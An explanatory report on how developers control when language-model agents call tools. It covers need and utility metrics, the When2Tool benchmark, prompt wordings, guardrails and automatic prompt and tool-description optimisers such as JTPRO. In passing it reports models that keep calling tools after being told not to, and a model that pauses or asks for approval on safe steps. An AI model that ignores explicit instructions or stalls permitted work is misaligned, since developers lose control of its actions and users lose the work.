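# How developers control when language-model agents use tools: prompts, guardrails, training and routers, compared with control through activations

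## What it means to control a tool call, and how errors are measured

A language model produces text, but on its own it cannot look up today's exchange rate, run a program or send an email. Developers therefore connect it to tools, which are software such as a web search, a calculator or a company's order database. The model, its tools and the software that links them make up a language-model agent. At each step of a task, the agent either calls a tool or answers without one. Developers want to control that choice because every call takes time and costs money, a search can return misleading text, and some tools, such as one that issues refunds, change things outside the conversation.

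An agent can make two kinds of error when deciding whether to call a tool. Tool overuse is calling a tool when the model would have succeeded without it, and tool underuse is answering without a tool that the agent needed. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026), a study of interventions inside tool-using models, calls these errors "over-delegation" and "tool bypass".

### One request through the loop

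The developer writes a system prompt and a list of tools in advance. The system prompt contains instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Each entry in the tool list gives the tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the arguments it accepts. According to OpenAI's guide *Function calling*, the company inserts these entries into the system message in a format it has trained its models on. A tool description is therefore part of the prompt, and its wording can change what the model does.

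Suppose a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model replies with a tool call, a piece of structured output that names the tool get_weather and gives Paris as its argument. Anthropic's guide *How tool use works* says that the model "never runs anything on its own". The software around the model, called the harness, reads the call, runs the lookup and adds the result (25 degrees, in OpenAI's example) to the conversation. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which either answers the user or makes another call. The loop ends when a reply contains no call, or when the model stops for another reason, such as a length limit.

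A single request can involve many decisions about whether to call a tool. Each result adds text to the model's context and may make another call more or less justified.

Developers and researchers act on this loop at different points.

| Point in the loop | Method | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the main model receives the request | Routers and tool retrievers | Whether a tool is used, or which tools or models handle the request |
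| The text that the model receives | Prompts and tool descriptions, written by hand or optimised automatically | The instructions about when to call |
| The model itself, before deployment | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | The model's general tendency to call |
| While the model processes the request | Probes and steering vectors | The choice between calling and answering, read or altered inside the model |
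| Before or during the reply | Estimates of uncertainty | Whether low confidence triggers a call |
| After the model has written a call | Guardrails | Whether the harness runs the call, blocks it or asks a person |

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. Reinforcement learning also adjusts the weights, but the developer rewards good behaviour instead of supplying examples to copy. Activations, or hidden states, are the vectors of numbers that the model computes at each layer while it processes a text, so they are new for each request while the weights stay the same. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from activations, and a steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or remove from activations to change the model's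 behaviour.

The last row of the table depends on where the tool runs. The developer's own harness runs most tools, so it can inspect a call before executing it. Anthropic also offers code that runs the loop automatically, but its documentation, *Tool runner (SDK)*, advises developers who want human approval or conditional execution to write the loop themselves. A few tools, including web search and code execution, run on Anthropic's servers. Those calls have usually finished by the time the response reaches the developer, so a check inside the developer's loop would come too late to stop them.

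### Is a tool needed, will it help, which one, and is it allowed?

A developer who wants better tool use may be trying to improve any of four decisions: whether the task needs a tool, whether the available tool will help, which tool is right, and whether the agent is allowed to make the call. A method that handles one of these decisions may not help with the others.

A classifier might correctly predict, before a model answers, that the model will get the founding year of a small village bakery wrong. The model therefore needs a tool, but the classifier has no information on whether any web page gives the year, which of two search engines covers the region, or whether company policy allows searches outside the firm.

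A developer can test whether a tool helps by comparing answers with and without it. Scoring answers to last month's questions this way might show that search improves answers about prices but worsens answers about definitions. The developer can then predict how much search will improve the next answer about prices. The scores do not show whether the query is allowed to include the customer's details. A predicted improvement also does not prove that search is needed, because it may only make a good answer slightly better.

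To choose among tools, developers often use a component that ranks the tools by their similarity to the request. Given "what is 7 plus 5?", it ranks the calculator first, which is the right tool, although the task doesn't require one.

Fixed rules usually determine whether a tool call is permitted. A rule that blocks refunds above $100 stops a $500 refund even if the customer deserves it, and allows a $40 refund to the wrong person.

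Evaluators have begun to score these errors separately. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for grading agents, gives its judges separate entries for choosing the wrong tool, using a tool when the task requires none, and ignoring a tool that would have solved the problem. It also covers systems in which the agent must use designated tools to read files or reach the web. In these systems, an agent that opens a file directly with its own Python code has probably made an error even if the code works. A benchmark that grades only final answers would still record a success if the answer were correct.

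There is some disagreement about which of the first two questions should govern. *Position: Agent Should Invoke External Tools ONLY When Epistemically Necessary*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, takes the stricter side. It argues that a call is justified only if the agent cannot complete the task reliably by reasoning over what is already in its context. Its reasons include efficiency and the concern that unnecessary delegation can hold back the development of the agent's own reasoning. A developer who cares only about the quality of current answers has less reason to accept this standard, since it rules out calls that would improve an adequate answer.

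### Need, utility and affordability

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, made these ideas measurable. They run the same model on the same question under three conditions: without the tool, with the tool required, and with the model free to choose whether to use it. They use the first two conditions to judge the model's choice in the third.

Write s₀(x) for the model's score on question x without the tool and s₁(x) for its score with the tool, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Let q be the lowest acceptable score. Then:

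- Need: N(x) = 1 if s₀(x) < q, and 0 otherwise.
- Utility: U(x) = s₁(x) − s₀(x).

The utility of a tool call, U(x), can be positive, zero or negative. If calls take no money or time, the best policy is to call whenever U(x) > 0. Otherwise, it is to call only when U(x) outweighs the money and time spent, which the developer must express in the same units as the score.

Affordability avoids that conversion by fixing the number of calls. With at most K calls allowed, the best allocation picks the K questions with the largest positive utility U(x), and its total gain is the sum of those utilities. Suppose K is 2 and five questions have utilities of +0.3, −0.2, 0, +0.5 and +0.1. The best allocation uses its calls on the first and fourth questions and gains 0.8. A model that works through the list in order and calls on the first, second and fourth questions gains only 0.1, because the third call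 exceeds the limit. Wu and colleagues score a model's own choices this way, counting only its first K calls.

Two consequences of these definitions matter for every method of control. First, a score cannot exceed 1, so utility cannot exceed 1 − s₀(x). If the model already answers a question perfectly, the tool cannot improve the answer, but it can still make it worse. Second, need depends only on the model and the question, while utility also depends on what the tool will return and how well the model will use it, which are unknown before the call. Wu and colleagues found need easier to predict than utility when they trained estimators on the models' hidden states.

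### What search did to 500 answers

The main test in *To Call or Not to Call* used 500 names of people, places, products and other entities, which the researchers drew from real ChatGPT conversations. For each name, they asked the model for a paragraph about the entity. Some names are common and others are obscure, and 238 have no Wikipedia page. The tool was a Google search that returned up to five results, each with a title, a snippet and a web address.

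To score a paragraph, the researchers had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, split it into claims and check each one against the web. The score is the share of claims found correct. A reply with no checkable claims gets zero, so an admission of ignorance scores the same as a paragraph in which every claim is false. Three annotators checked GPT-4o's verdicts on a sample of 100 responses and agreed with between 92.1% and 99.9% of them. Wu and colleagues treat this as limited validation because the annotators disagreed with so few verdicts that the sample could hardly show whether they would have caught GPT-4o's mistakes.

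The most detailed results are for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters. The researchers sorted its scores into low (up to 0.1), middle (0.1 to 0.9) and high (0.9 and above), and counted a question as needing search if the model's score without search was low or middle. By this rule, 350 of the 500 questions needed search.

| | Moved to a higher band with search | Stayed in the same band | Moved to a lower band |
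|---|---|---|---|
| With need (350) | 154 (44%) | 188 | 8 |
| Without need (150) | not possible | 102 | 48 (32%) |
| All (500) | 154 | 290 (58%) | 56 |

Search helped in fewer than half of the cases where the model needed help, and did harm in about a third of the cases where the model didn't need it. By this measure, search made no difference for 58% of the questions.

The 58% does not show that most searches failed to help, because a question counts as unchanged whenever its score stays in the same band. A paragraph that goes from 0.2 to 0.8 counts as unchanged because both scores fall in the middle band, and 175 of the 290 unchanged cases started and ended in that band. Search helped more often when judged by the paper's exact scores. The best policy in hindsight, which searches whenever the exact score rises, searched on 61% of the questions, or about 305. Roughly half of those questions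 must have improved without leaving their band.

In one of the harmful cases, GPT-OSS-120B was asked about "Sky Blue". Without search, it described the colour, and every claim passed. With search, it received results about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and a women's team in New Jersey. It wrote about the clubs instead, and its score fell to 0.58. The search engine worked correctly, but its results led the model to a different subject, on which it made more mistakes.

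The table shows the average score under each policy. The percentage in brackets is the call rate, the share of questions on which the model searched.

| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Chooses for itself | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
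| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Of the models from Mistral and Meta (the maker of Llama), one never searched and the other always did. GPT-5.5, a commercial OpenAI model, searched at a rate of 32%, close to the hindsight policy's 39%, but its average was no higher than if it had never searched. A call rate that looks sensible therefore doesn't show that the model searched on the right questions.

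The GPT-5.5 row also shows that an average can hide large effects. Searching every time raised the score only from 0.85 to 0.86, but the hindsight policy, which keeps the gains from search and avoids the losses, reached 0.94. The gains therefore averaged 0.09 per question and the losses 0.08, so they almost cancelled out.

The 0.94 comes from a policy that answers each question both with and without search, scores both answers and keeps the better one. A real agent must choose before it has either answer, so Wu and colleagues call this policy an upper bound. The bound is probably loose for GPT-5.5, because the researchers had to run that model with some randomness in its output, and two answers to the same question can differ in quality by chance. If search had no effect and every answer were right with probability 0.85, picking the better of two independent answers would still yield 0.98.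 The real effect must be smaller, because the scores are fractions and the two answers are unlikely to be independent, but some of the gap between 0.85 and 0.94 may be chance variation that no method of control could exploit. The problem is less serious for the six open models, which ran without this randomness.

Results also depend heavily on the task. On 500 factual questions based on real user requests, forced search lowered GPT-OSS-120B's average score from 0.53 to 0.45. On 314 short factual questions, it doubled the same model's score from 0.38 to 0.76 but lowered GPT-5.5's from 0.65 to 0.57. When the task was squaring numbers of up to 40 digits, a calculator raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.11 to a perfect score. Developers cannot assume that a finding about when tools help in one of these settings holds in another without testing it there.

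Wu and colleagues also asked each model, in prompts that did not describe the tool, whether it needed help with the question or already had the answer, and compared these reports with its tool calls. GPT-OSS-120B mostly called the tool when it had reported a need. GPT-5.5 sometimes called it after reporting no need, and Llama's calls bore little relation to its reports. Small changes in wording shifted the reports noticeably. A wrong call can therefore come from an inaccurate self-report or from a failure to act on an accurate one, and the remedies may differ.

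### How a benchmark labels need

Most older benchmarks for tool use are built on the assumption that every task needs a tool, and they test whether the model uses it correctly. To test whether the model makes the right decision about calling a tool, a benchmark must also include tasks that the model can solve alone, and label them as such. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a benchmark, When2Tool. It has 18 environments, each with its own task type and tools, and a total of 2,700 test tasks and 1,080 training tasks.

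The environments cover three reasons a model may need a tool. The numbers may be too large to handle without a calculator, the model may lack a fact, or it may have all the information but must follow many steps without a mistake, as when it predicts the output of a program. For each reason, there are five environments with self-contained tasks and one with three dependent steps, where the result of the first is the input to the second.

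Every environment has tasks at three levels of difficulty. An easy arithmetic task is 20 + 20, and a hard one is multiplying numbers in the billions or trillions. An easy factual task is to give the year of the first Moon landing. A hard one is to say when the Accord of Velmorath was signed, an event the researchers invented, so no model can have seen the answer in training. Most models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail on medium tasks, such as giving the date of the Treaty of Tordesillas.

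All the tools are local simulations and a program checks the answers, so the benchmark is easy to run and repeat. But a simulated tool returns the right result whenever the model calls it properly, so nothing like the Sky Blue case can occur. When2Tool tests need far more than utility, and it does not test permission.

A task's difficulty level is a poor label for whether a model needs a tool, because models differ in what they can solve without one. Labelling by difficulty would count any call on an easy task as overuse and any missing call on a hard task as underuse. Sun and colleagues ran every task without tools. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved 37.0% of the easy tasks in the test set and 6.3% of the hard ones. Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, solved 82.8% and 21.3%. A fixed label of "no tool needed" on the easy tasks would therefore be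 wrong about 63% of the time for the small model and about 17% of the time for the larger one.

The same problem affects one of the examples Sun and colleagues give of overuse, in which Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks. If that model fails most easy tasks on its own, many of those calls were probably justified. Llama-3.3-70B's 1,482 calls on the same tasks are stronger evidence of overuse, because that model solves about three quarters of them without help. One environment requires two calls for a single lookup, however, so a total above 750 does not by itself show waste.

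For their probe, Sun and colleagues therefore label need separately for each model. They have the model answer without tools and mark every task it fails as needing a tool. This is the same idea as N(x) above, with a right-or-wrong score. The labels are still somewhat noisy. If the model solves a task half the time, the label depends on the run, and a lucky guess on a question such as whether 104,729 is prime gets the task marked "no tool needed". A developer who replaces the model also has to collect the labels again.

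### Accuracy cost per saved call

A method that reduces calls usually loses some correct answers as well. To compare methods, Sun and colleagues divide the change in accuracy by the number of calls saved:

accuracy cost per saved call = ΔAcc / (−ΔTC)

Here ΔAcc is the change in accuracy in percentage points and ΔTC is the change in the average number of tool calls per task, both relative to the agent's ordinary behaviour. The more negative the result, the more accuracy the agent lost for each call it avoided. A positive result means that accuracy rose while the number of calls fell.

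A hypothetical agent makes 120 calls on 100 tasks and gets 90 tasks right. After the developer tells it to use tools sparingly, it makes 80 calls and gets 86 tasks right. Accuracy changes by −4 points and the agent saves 0.4 calls per task, so the change in accuracy for each call saved per task is −4 / 0.4 = −10 points. This means the agent loses one correct answer for every ten calls it saves.

Suppose half of the tasks were easy and half were hard, and that 30 of the 40 saved calls came from easy tasks with no loss of accuracy, while the other 10 came from hard tasks and caused all four new errors. The measure is 0 for the easy tasks. On the 50 hard tasks, accuracy fell by 8 points and calls per task fell by 0.2, so the measure is −40. The overall figure of −10 would not show that the agent had begun to skip calls it needed, so Sun and colleagues report the measure by level of difficulty.

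Because the measure is a ratio, it does not show how many calls a method removes. A method that removes one useless call from a thousand tasks gets a perfect score of 0 but saves almost nothing. The measure also counts all calls equally, although a local calculator is free and a commercial search is not. A fair comparison needs each method's accuracy and number of calls, a pair known as an operating point. Several such pairs per method are preferable, so that a developer can compare accuracy at the same number of calls.

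## Telling the model in the prompt when to use tools

The simplest way to change how often an agent calls tools is to add an instruction to its system prompt, such as "use search only if necessary".

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token according to probabilities it computes from all the text so far. The first tokens of a reply usually settle whether it becomes a tool call or an answer. An instruction is part of the text so far, so it shifts those probabilities. Suppose a model opens with a search 70% of the time when a user asks for a city's population. If the developer adds to the prompt that searches are expensive, the figure might fall to 40%. Companies also train their models to respond to instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* lists tool calling and instruction following among the skills the company worked on for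 that model.

However, nothing enforces the instruction. The tool is still on the model's list of tools, and an ordinary harness will run any valid call the model writes, including one the prompt forbids. A developer who needs certainty has to use the API settings that force or forbid calls, or a check outside the model.

### Three wordings for one search tool

An instruction can permit, discourage or require the use of a tool. The table shows how each wording should affect the model's response to an easy question and to one that needs current information, if the model complies.

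| Instruction | "What is the capital of France?" | "How many yen is a euro worth today?" |
|---|---|---|
| "You can use web_search to look things up." | Depends on the model's habits from training | Depends on the model's habits from training |
| "Searches are expensive. Use web_search only if you cannot answer without it." | Answers directly | Searches, if the model recognises that it lacks today's rate |
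| "Always call web_search before you answer." | Searches without need | Searches |

The second wording works only as well as the model judges its own knowledge. The third doesn't rely on that judgement, but it leads to overuse. A developer can also name the kinds of question that call for a search, such as prices and news, which replaces the model's judgement with the developer's. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* (November 2026 version) includes such an instruction for questions about children's medicines. It directs Claude, the company's model, to take the dose of an over-the-counter product from the label instead of from memory. If Claude has web search, it looks up the label first, which makes the answer slower and more expensive.

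### The advice of OpenAI and Anthropic

Much of the companies' advice is about prompts that make models use tools too often. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may overuse tools when given prompts written to get more tool use out of earlier models. It recommends softening "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." to "Use this tool when...", and replacing "If in doubt, use [tool]" with a condition, such as using the tool when it would improve the model's understanding of the problem. If the model still calls tools too readily, the developer can lower its effort, a setting that governs how much thinking and work the model puts into a request.

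Lower effort can cause the opposite error in another model. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* (September 2026) reports that at low effort the model searches less than its predecessor and answers more often from memory. It suggests raising the effort for the affected turns or adding an instruction to search whenever a question centres on a name from a fast-moving field. The instruction includes names the model recognises, because partial knowledge can make an outdated answer sound authoritative.

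According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* (October 2026 version), GPT-6 Astra may stop to ask the user a question where earlier models would have made an assumption and carried on. It may also delegate less work to subagents (further agents working in parallel) than a developer wants. On small coding tasks, though, it tends to run more tests than the change requires. OpenAI supplies a separate prompt for each problem. One tells the model that it needs no permission for reversible or read-only steps, and another tells it to repeat tests only when something new justifies them. A general instruction to use tools more, or less, would improve one of these behaviours and worsen another.

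For the older GPT-5.6, OpenAI recommends listing only the tools the task needs and stating each rule once, because repeating "ask first" can lead the model to request approval for safe actions. In a sample of the company's internal coding tests, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut tokens by 41–66%. These figures are for whole prompts, so they don't isolate the effect of any instruction about tools.

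Anthropic's advice on payments shows how an instruction can cause problems even when the model obeys it. The company offers a block of text that tells Claude never to send a payment itself. But in some systems, Claude can request approval for a payment only by calling the payment tool, which holds the request until a person approves it. The block would stop Claude from making that call, so Anthropic tells developers to add a separate tool for requesting payments, or to leave out the two sentences that forbid payments. It also says that the block "doesn't enforce anything", and advises having a person approve every call to a tool that can move money.

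All of this advice comes from developers writing about their own products, and it includes few measurements of how much a given wording changes the number of tool calls.

### Five instructions on 2,250 tasks

Sun and colleagues measured that effect on When2Tool. They tested four Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion. The test consisted of the 2,250 single-step tasks. The tools stayed available throughout, and only the instruction changed:

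- Force: tool use is mandatory.
- Default: no instruction about when to call.
- Necessary: use tools only if necessary.
- Sparse: tools are expensive, so use them sparingly.
- No Tool: do not use any tools.

With no instruction, four of the six models averaged more than one call per task, and the other two averaged slightly fewer than one. One of the 15 environments requires two calls per task, so an agent that used the tools as designed on every task would average 1.07. Qwen3-32B averaged exactly that, although it can solve most of the easy tasks without tools. The Llama models averaged 1.65 and 1.95, so many of their calls must have been on tasks where they had already used a tool.

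The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, calls per task for the five larger models.

| Model | Default | Only if necessary | Use sparingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% (0.94) | 85.7% (0.82) | 70.7% (0.22) |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% (0.98) | 93.5% (0.97) | 77.3% (0.45) |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% (1.07) | 93.5% (1.06) | 93.3% (0.85) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% (1.65) | 77.7% (1.58) | 81.4% (1.27) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1% (1.95) | 84.4% (1.77) | 84.2% (1.52) |

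Sun and colleagues conclude that telling a model to use tools "only if necessary" produces almost the same behaviour as giving no instruction. This holds for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, but with the instruction Qwen3-4B made 13% fewer calls and lost 3.5 points of accuracy, while Llama-3.3-70B made 9% fewer calls and gained 1.3 points.

The instruction "Use sparingly" lowered accuracy by an average of 8.4 points across the six models, but no model's change was close to that average. Qwen3-4B made 77% fewer calls and lost 18.5 points, while Qwen3-14B made 54% fewer and lost about 16. Qwen3-1.7B lost 18 points. The other three models cut their calls by only about a fifth. Of these, Qwen3-32B lost less than a point, and both Llama models became more accurate, perhaps because they gave up repeated calls that had not been helping.

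The loss of accuracy per saved call was largest on hard tasks. Qwen3-4B lost 17.3 points per saved call on easy tasks and 42.4 on hard ones. Hard tasks are those a model will probably fail without the tool, so even a model that skipped calls at random would lose more answers there. The difference is therefore weak evidence for Sun and colleagues' claim that the instruction suppresses calls indiscriminately. The number of calls is better evidence of how the models chose. Averaged over the six models, calls fell by 0.55 per easy task and 0.35 per hard task. The models did tend to skip calls on easy tasks, but they also skipped many calls that they needed.

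The six models kept calling tools even when the No Tool instruction banned them from doing so. They averaged about 0.6 calls per task, a little under half their default, and their accuracy fell by 28.7 points. Qwen3-32B complied better than most but still made 451 calls.

Developers also have limited precision in setting a tool-call budget this way, because each instruction gives only one operating point per model. A developer using Qwen3-4B might want about 0.6 calls per task, but "only if necessary" gives 0.82 and "use sparingly" gives 0.22. An intermediate wording might land in between, but the developer would have to test it to find out where. The developer could also send half of the requests with no instruction and half with "use sparingly". That would average 0.58 calls at about 80% accuracy, but the stricter prompt would be assigned at random, regardless of which requests needed a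 tool.

### The same words on other tasks

An instruction that reduces calls in one setting can increase them in another. Sun and colleagues tested the same five instructions on several sets of questions with Qwen3-4B, which could use a search tool. The table shows the number of searches, with accuracy in brackets, on 250 questions from Natural Questions, which mostly need one fact, and 250 from HotpotQA, which require combining two facts.

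| Instruction | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 252 (44.8%) | 367 (26.0%) |
| Default | 263 (44.8%) | 802 (26.0%) |
| Necessary | 377 (42.8%) | 726 (26.4%) |
| Sparse | 353 (42.0%) | 452 (24.8%) |
| No Tool | 170 (35.6%) | 166 (19.2%) |

On Natural Questions, the model searched more when the prompt told it to search sparingly, or only if necessary, than when the prompt gave no instruction. On HotpotQA, requiring the model to use tools cut the number of searches by more than half, with no change in accuracy. A model required to search may do so once, which satisfies the instruction, and then answer. With only 250 questions in each set, accuracy differences of two or three points could be due to chance, but the differences in the number of searches are much too large to be.

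"Use sparingly" also worked much better on When2Tool's 450 three-step tasks than on the single-step ones. It cut Qwen3-4B's calls on the three-step tasks from 1,719 to 83, and accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.6%. Most of the original calls were evidently unnecessary, since the model scored 75.9% even when the prompt forbade tools and it made only 13 calls. But the same instruction lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 87.5% to 74.4%.

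### Asking the model to reason first

The second half of the experiment repeated all five instructions and added another: before acting, the model had to reason in writing about whether it could solve the task directly or needed a tool. This reasoning becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next token, so a model that has just written that 20 + 20 is simple arithmetic is more likely to continue with the answer than with a call to the calculator.

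When the prompt told Qwen3-14B to use tools sparingly, reasoning raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 85.5% with almost the same number of calls (1,020 without reasoning and 1,034 with it). On easy tasks, reasoning cut its loss per saved call from 14.9 points to 6.6. On hard tasks it still lost 34.7 points per saved call, because its reasoning sometimes led it to skip a call it needed. Some of the improvement may have come from writing out the steps of calculations, which can make direct answers more accurate, rather than from better choices about when to call a tool. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

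In the same comparison, Qwen3-4B gained only about two points. The largest gain was on the three-step tasks, where Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 21.2% to 55.7% and its calls fell from 1,180 to 345 when it reasoned first. Sun and colleagues suggest that writing out a plan helps a small model organise a chain of steps. Reasoning uses extra tokens, which offsets part of the savings from fewer calls.

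Reasoning first almost eliminated tool calls in the Llama models. Under each of the five instructions, Llama-3.1-8B made at most 11 calls on the 2,250 tasks, and Llama-3.3-70B made none. The models often wrote that they would use a tool but then continued in prose without producing a call the harness could read, so the task ended. Under the default instruction, the 8B model's score fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, and the 70B model's from 83.1% to 47.9%.

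The models therefore seem to have failed mainly on format, which is little evidence of whether they could judge when they needed a tool. Llama-3.3-70B's scores support this. It made no calls under any instruction, but it scored 42.4% when the prompt made tools mandatory and 54.8% when the prompt forbade them, presumably because it at least tried to answer in the second case. Sun and colleagues' averages for reasoning first include both Llama models, so they understate the method's effect on a model that can still make calls after reasoning.

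Newer commercial models already reason before they act. On Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, for example, developers cannot turn thinking off, so an instruction to reason first probably adds little. The API also returns thinking in blocks separate from the tool calls, which should make the Llama failure less likely.

### Larger and closed models

All six models in the experiment have open weights, date from 2024 or 2025 and are small by the standards of 2026. The experiment gives mixed evidence on whether the problem shrinks as models improve. The largest Qwen3 model handled "use sparingly" far better than the smaller Qwen3 models, but Llama-3.3-70B, the largest of the six, made the most calls by default.

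Much of the evidence on the leading models of 2026 comes from their developers, and it is mixed. Anthropic reports that telling Claude Fable 5.1 to leave out unrequested additions to code substantially reduced them, with no measurable change in how often the model completed its tasks. However, it found that telling the later Claude Fable 5.2 to answer directly did not stop the model from deliberating at medium effort or above. Neither test counted tool calls, but together they suggest that even the newest models follow some instructions about how to work and ignore others.

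Prompting has these weaknesses, but developers who use a closed model through an API have few alternatives inside the model. They cannot read its activations or edit its weights themselves, and they often cannot write the opening words of its reply. Anthropic's API, for example, rejects requests that try to do this with Claude 4.6 and later models. Developers can always change the prompt, and the change applies from the next request.

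A developer can also read the prompt to look for the sentence that caused an unwanted tool call or pause. This is harder when an agent loads instructions from many files, and OpenAI notes that GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive to such files than the company's earlier models. OpenAI suggests telling the model to name the file and quote the instruction whenever an instruction makes it stop. The model may be wrong about why it stopped, but the developer can check that the quoted instruction exists, delete it and run the task again.

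## Rewriting prompts and tool descriptions automatically

A developer who tunes instructions by hand changes a sentence, runs the agent on some test tasks, reviews its mistakes and tries another change. This is slow when an agent has hundreds of tools, each with its own description. Researchers have therefore built optimisers, programs that repeat the same cycle but use a language model to rewrite the text. Optimisers do not change the agent's weights, so developers can also use them with closed models.

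### The optimisation loop

An optimiser needs a set of tasks and a way to score the agent's work. Some optimisers compare the agent's tool calls with a list of correct ones, and others have a language model judge the final answer. A typical optimiser then repeats six steps:

1. It runs the agent on a small batch of training tasks with the current text.
2. It saves a trace of each run, which contains the request, the agent's calls and, if the tools really ran, their results.
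3. It gives the traces to a language model, which diagnoses the errors.
4. The language model proposes new text.
5. The optimiser runs the agent with the new text on held-out tasks, which the language model did not see while editing.
6. It keeps the new text if the score has risen, and otherwise goes back to the old text.

The held-out tasks guard against rules that fit only the training tasks. For example, after reading one failed request about the weather in Lisbon, the editing model might add "for Lisbon, call get_weather", which would fix that request but help with almost nothing else.

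Optimisers differ in what they may edit:

| What the optimiser edits | Example of an edit |
|---|---|
| System prompt | "Write all dates as year-month-day, whichever tool you call." |
| Tool description | "For news, use news_search instead." |
| Argument description | "Give the country as a two-letter code." |
| Tool code | The tool returns the data a customer has left, as well as the data used. |

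Edits to text change what the model reads before it calls a tool, while edits to code change what it reads afterwards.

Two general-purpose systems, DSPy and GEPA, often appear in this research. DSPy is a framework in which developers write a program as a series of model calls and leave the wording of the prompts to an optimiser. GEPA, which Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025, rewrites prompts by having a language model reflect on traces. It usually rewrites an agent's instructions, but developers can also use it on a set of tool descriptions by treating them as a prompt.

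### An example with invented numbers

A shop's assistant has two tools with overlapping descriptions:

- search_orders: "Gets information about a customer's order."
- track_parcel: "Gets the status of a customer's order."

The question "Has my payment gone through?" needs search_orders, but the word "status" makes track_parcel look like the better match. The developer tests the agent on 100 held-out requests. Of these, 40 need search_orders, 40 need track_parcel, and 20 need no tool because the system prompt contains the answer.

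A false positive for a tool is a request on which the agent called it wrongly. A false negative is a request on which the agent should have called it but didn't. F1 combines the two kinds of error into one score, with 1 as the best possible value:

F1 = 2 × correct calls / (2 × correct calls + false positives + false negatives)

| Before the rewrite | Correct calls | False positives | False negatives | F1 |
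|---|---|---|---|---|
| search_orders | 26 | 14 | 14 | 0.65 |
| track_parcel | 34 | 18 | 6 | 0.74 |

The agent confused the two tools on 20 requests, and each counts as a false negative for one tool and a false positive for the other. The other 12 false positives are calls on requests that needed no tool.

The optimiser shows similar errors from the training requests to a language model, which writes new descriptions:

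- search_orders: "Gets the items, price and payment status of an order. To find out where a parcel is, use track_parcel."
- track_parcel: "Gets the location and delivery date of a parcel that has shipped. For questions about items or payment, use search_orders."

| After the rewrite | Correct calls | False positives | False negatives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| search_orders | 37 | 10 | 3 | 0.85 |
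| track_parcel | 38 | 7 | 2 | 0.89 |

The agent now confuses the tools on only 5 requests. But it still makes 92 calls, and 12 of them are still on requests that needed no tool. To remove those calls, the optimiser would need training requests labelled "no tool", and the editing model would have to write a rule for when to call neither tool.

### JTPRO: editing the prompt and the tool descriptions together

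*JTPRO* (Ghoshal, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser from Oracle that edits the system prompt, tool descriptions and argument descriptions together, because the three depend on each other. For example, a general rule about dates only works if no tool description contradicts it. JTPRO compares each call the agent writes with the correct call for that request, without running the tools.

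JTPRO keeps a pool of versions, each consisting of a system prompt and a full set of tool descriptions. In each round, it uses a selection rule from GEPA to pick one version to improve. The rule keeps any version that gets the best score on at least one training task, discards versions that another version beats on every task, and then chooses at random, favouring versions that score best on more tasks. A version with a mediocre average can therefore still be chosen if, for example, it is the only one that handles date ranges correctly.

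JTPRO runs the agent with this version of the system prompt and tool descriptions on a small batch of requests and lists the errors, such as a wrong tool, a missing argument or a badly formatted value. A language model then edits the prompt and the descriptions of the tools involved. JTPRO merges these edits with the best version so far to keep useful older rules.

JTPRO next removes repeated advice from the tool descriptions. In one test set, the most common kind of argument appeared in 77 of 124 tools, many of which repeated the same formatting advice. JTPRO moves such advice into the system prompt and leaves a short pointer in each tool description. Finally, it runs the agent on the same batch again. If the score has improved, it tests the new version on a separate validation set and keeps it as the new best only if it also scores higher than the current best there.

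Ghoshal and colleagues define the error on one request roughly as follows:

error = a × [wrong tool] + b × [right tool] × (1 − share of arguments correct) + c × [anything wrong]

Each square bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 if false, and a, b and c are weights. With all weights set to 1, a call to the wrong tool has an error of 2. A call to the right tool with three of its four arguments correct has an error of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The formula has no term for the number of calls.

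The table shows results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. Overall success is the share of requests for which the model chose the right tool and got all its arguments right. The figure in brackets is the share for which it chose the right tool, regardless of the arguments.

| Test set | Not optimised | GEPA | JTPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolACE: about 1,000 tools, 121 requests | 62.4% (67.7%) | 67.8% (75.1%) | 73.6% (78.7%) |
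| ETID: 124 tools, 404 requests | 71.5% (94.0%) | 79.2% (97.9%) | 85.6% (95.8%) |
| SEAL-Tools: 1,138 tools, 100 requests | 28.8% (84.5%) | 31.1% (85.2%) | 33.6% (86.5%) |

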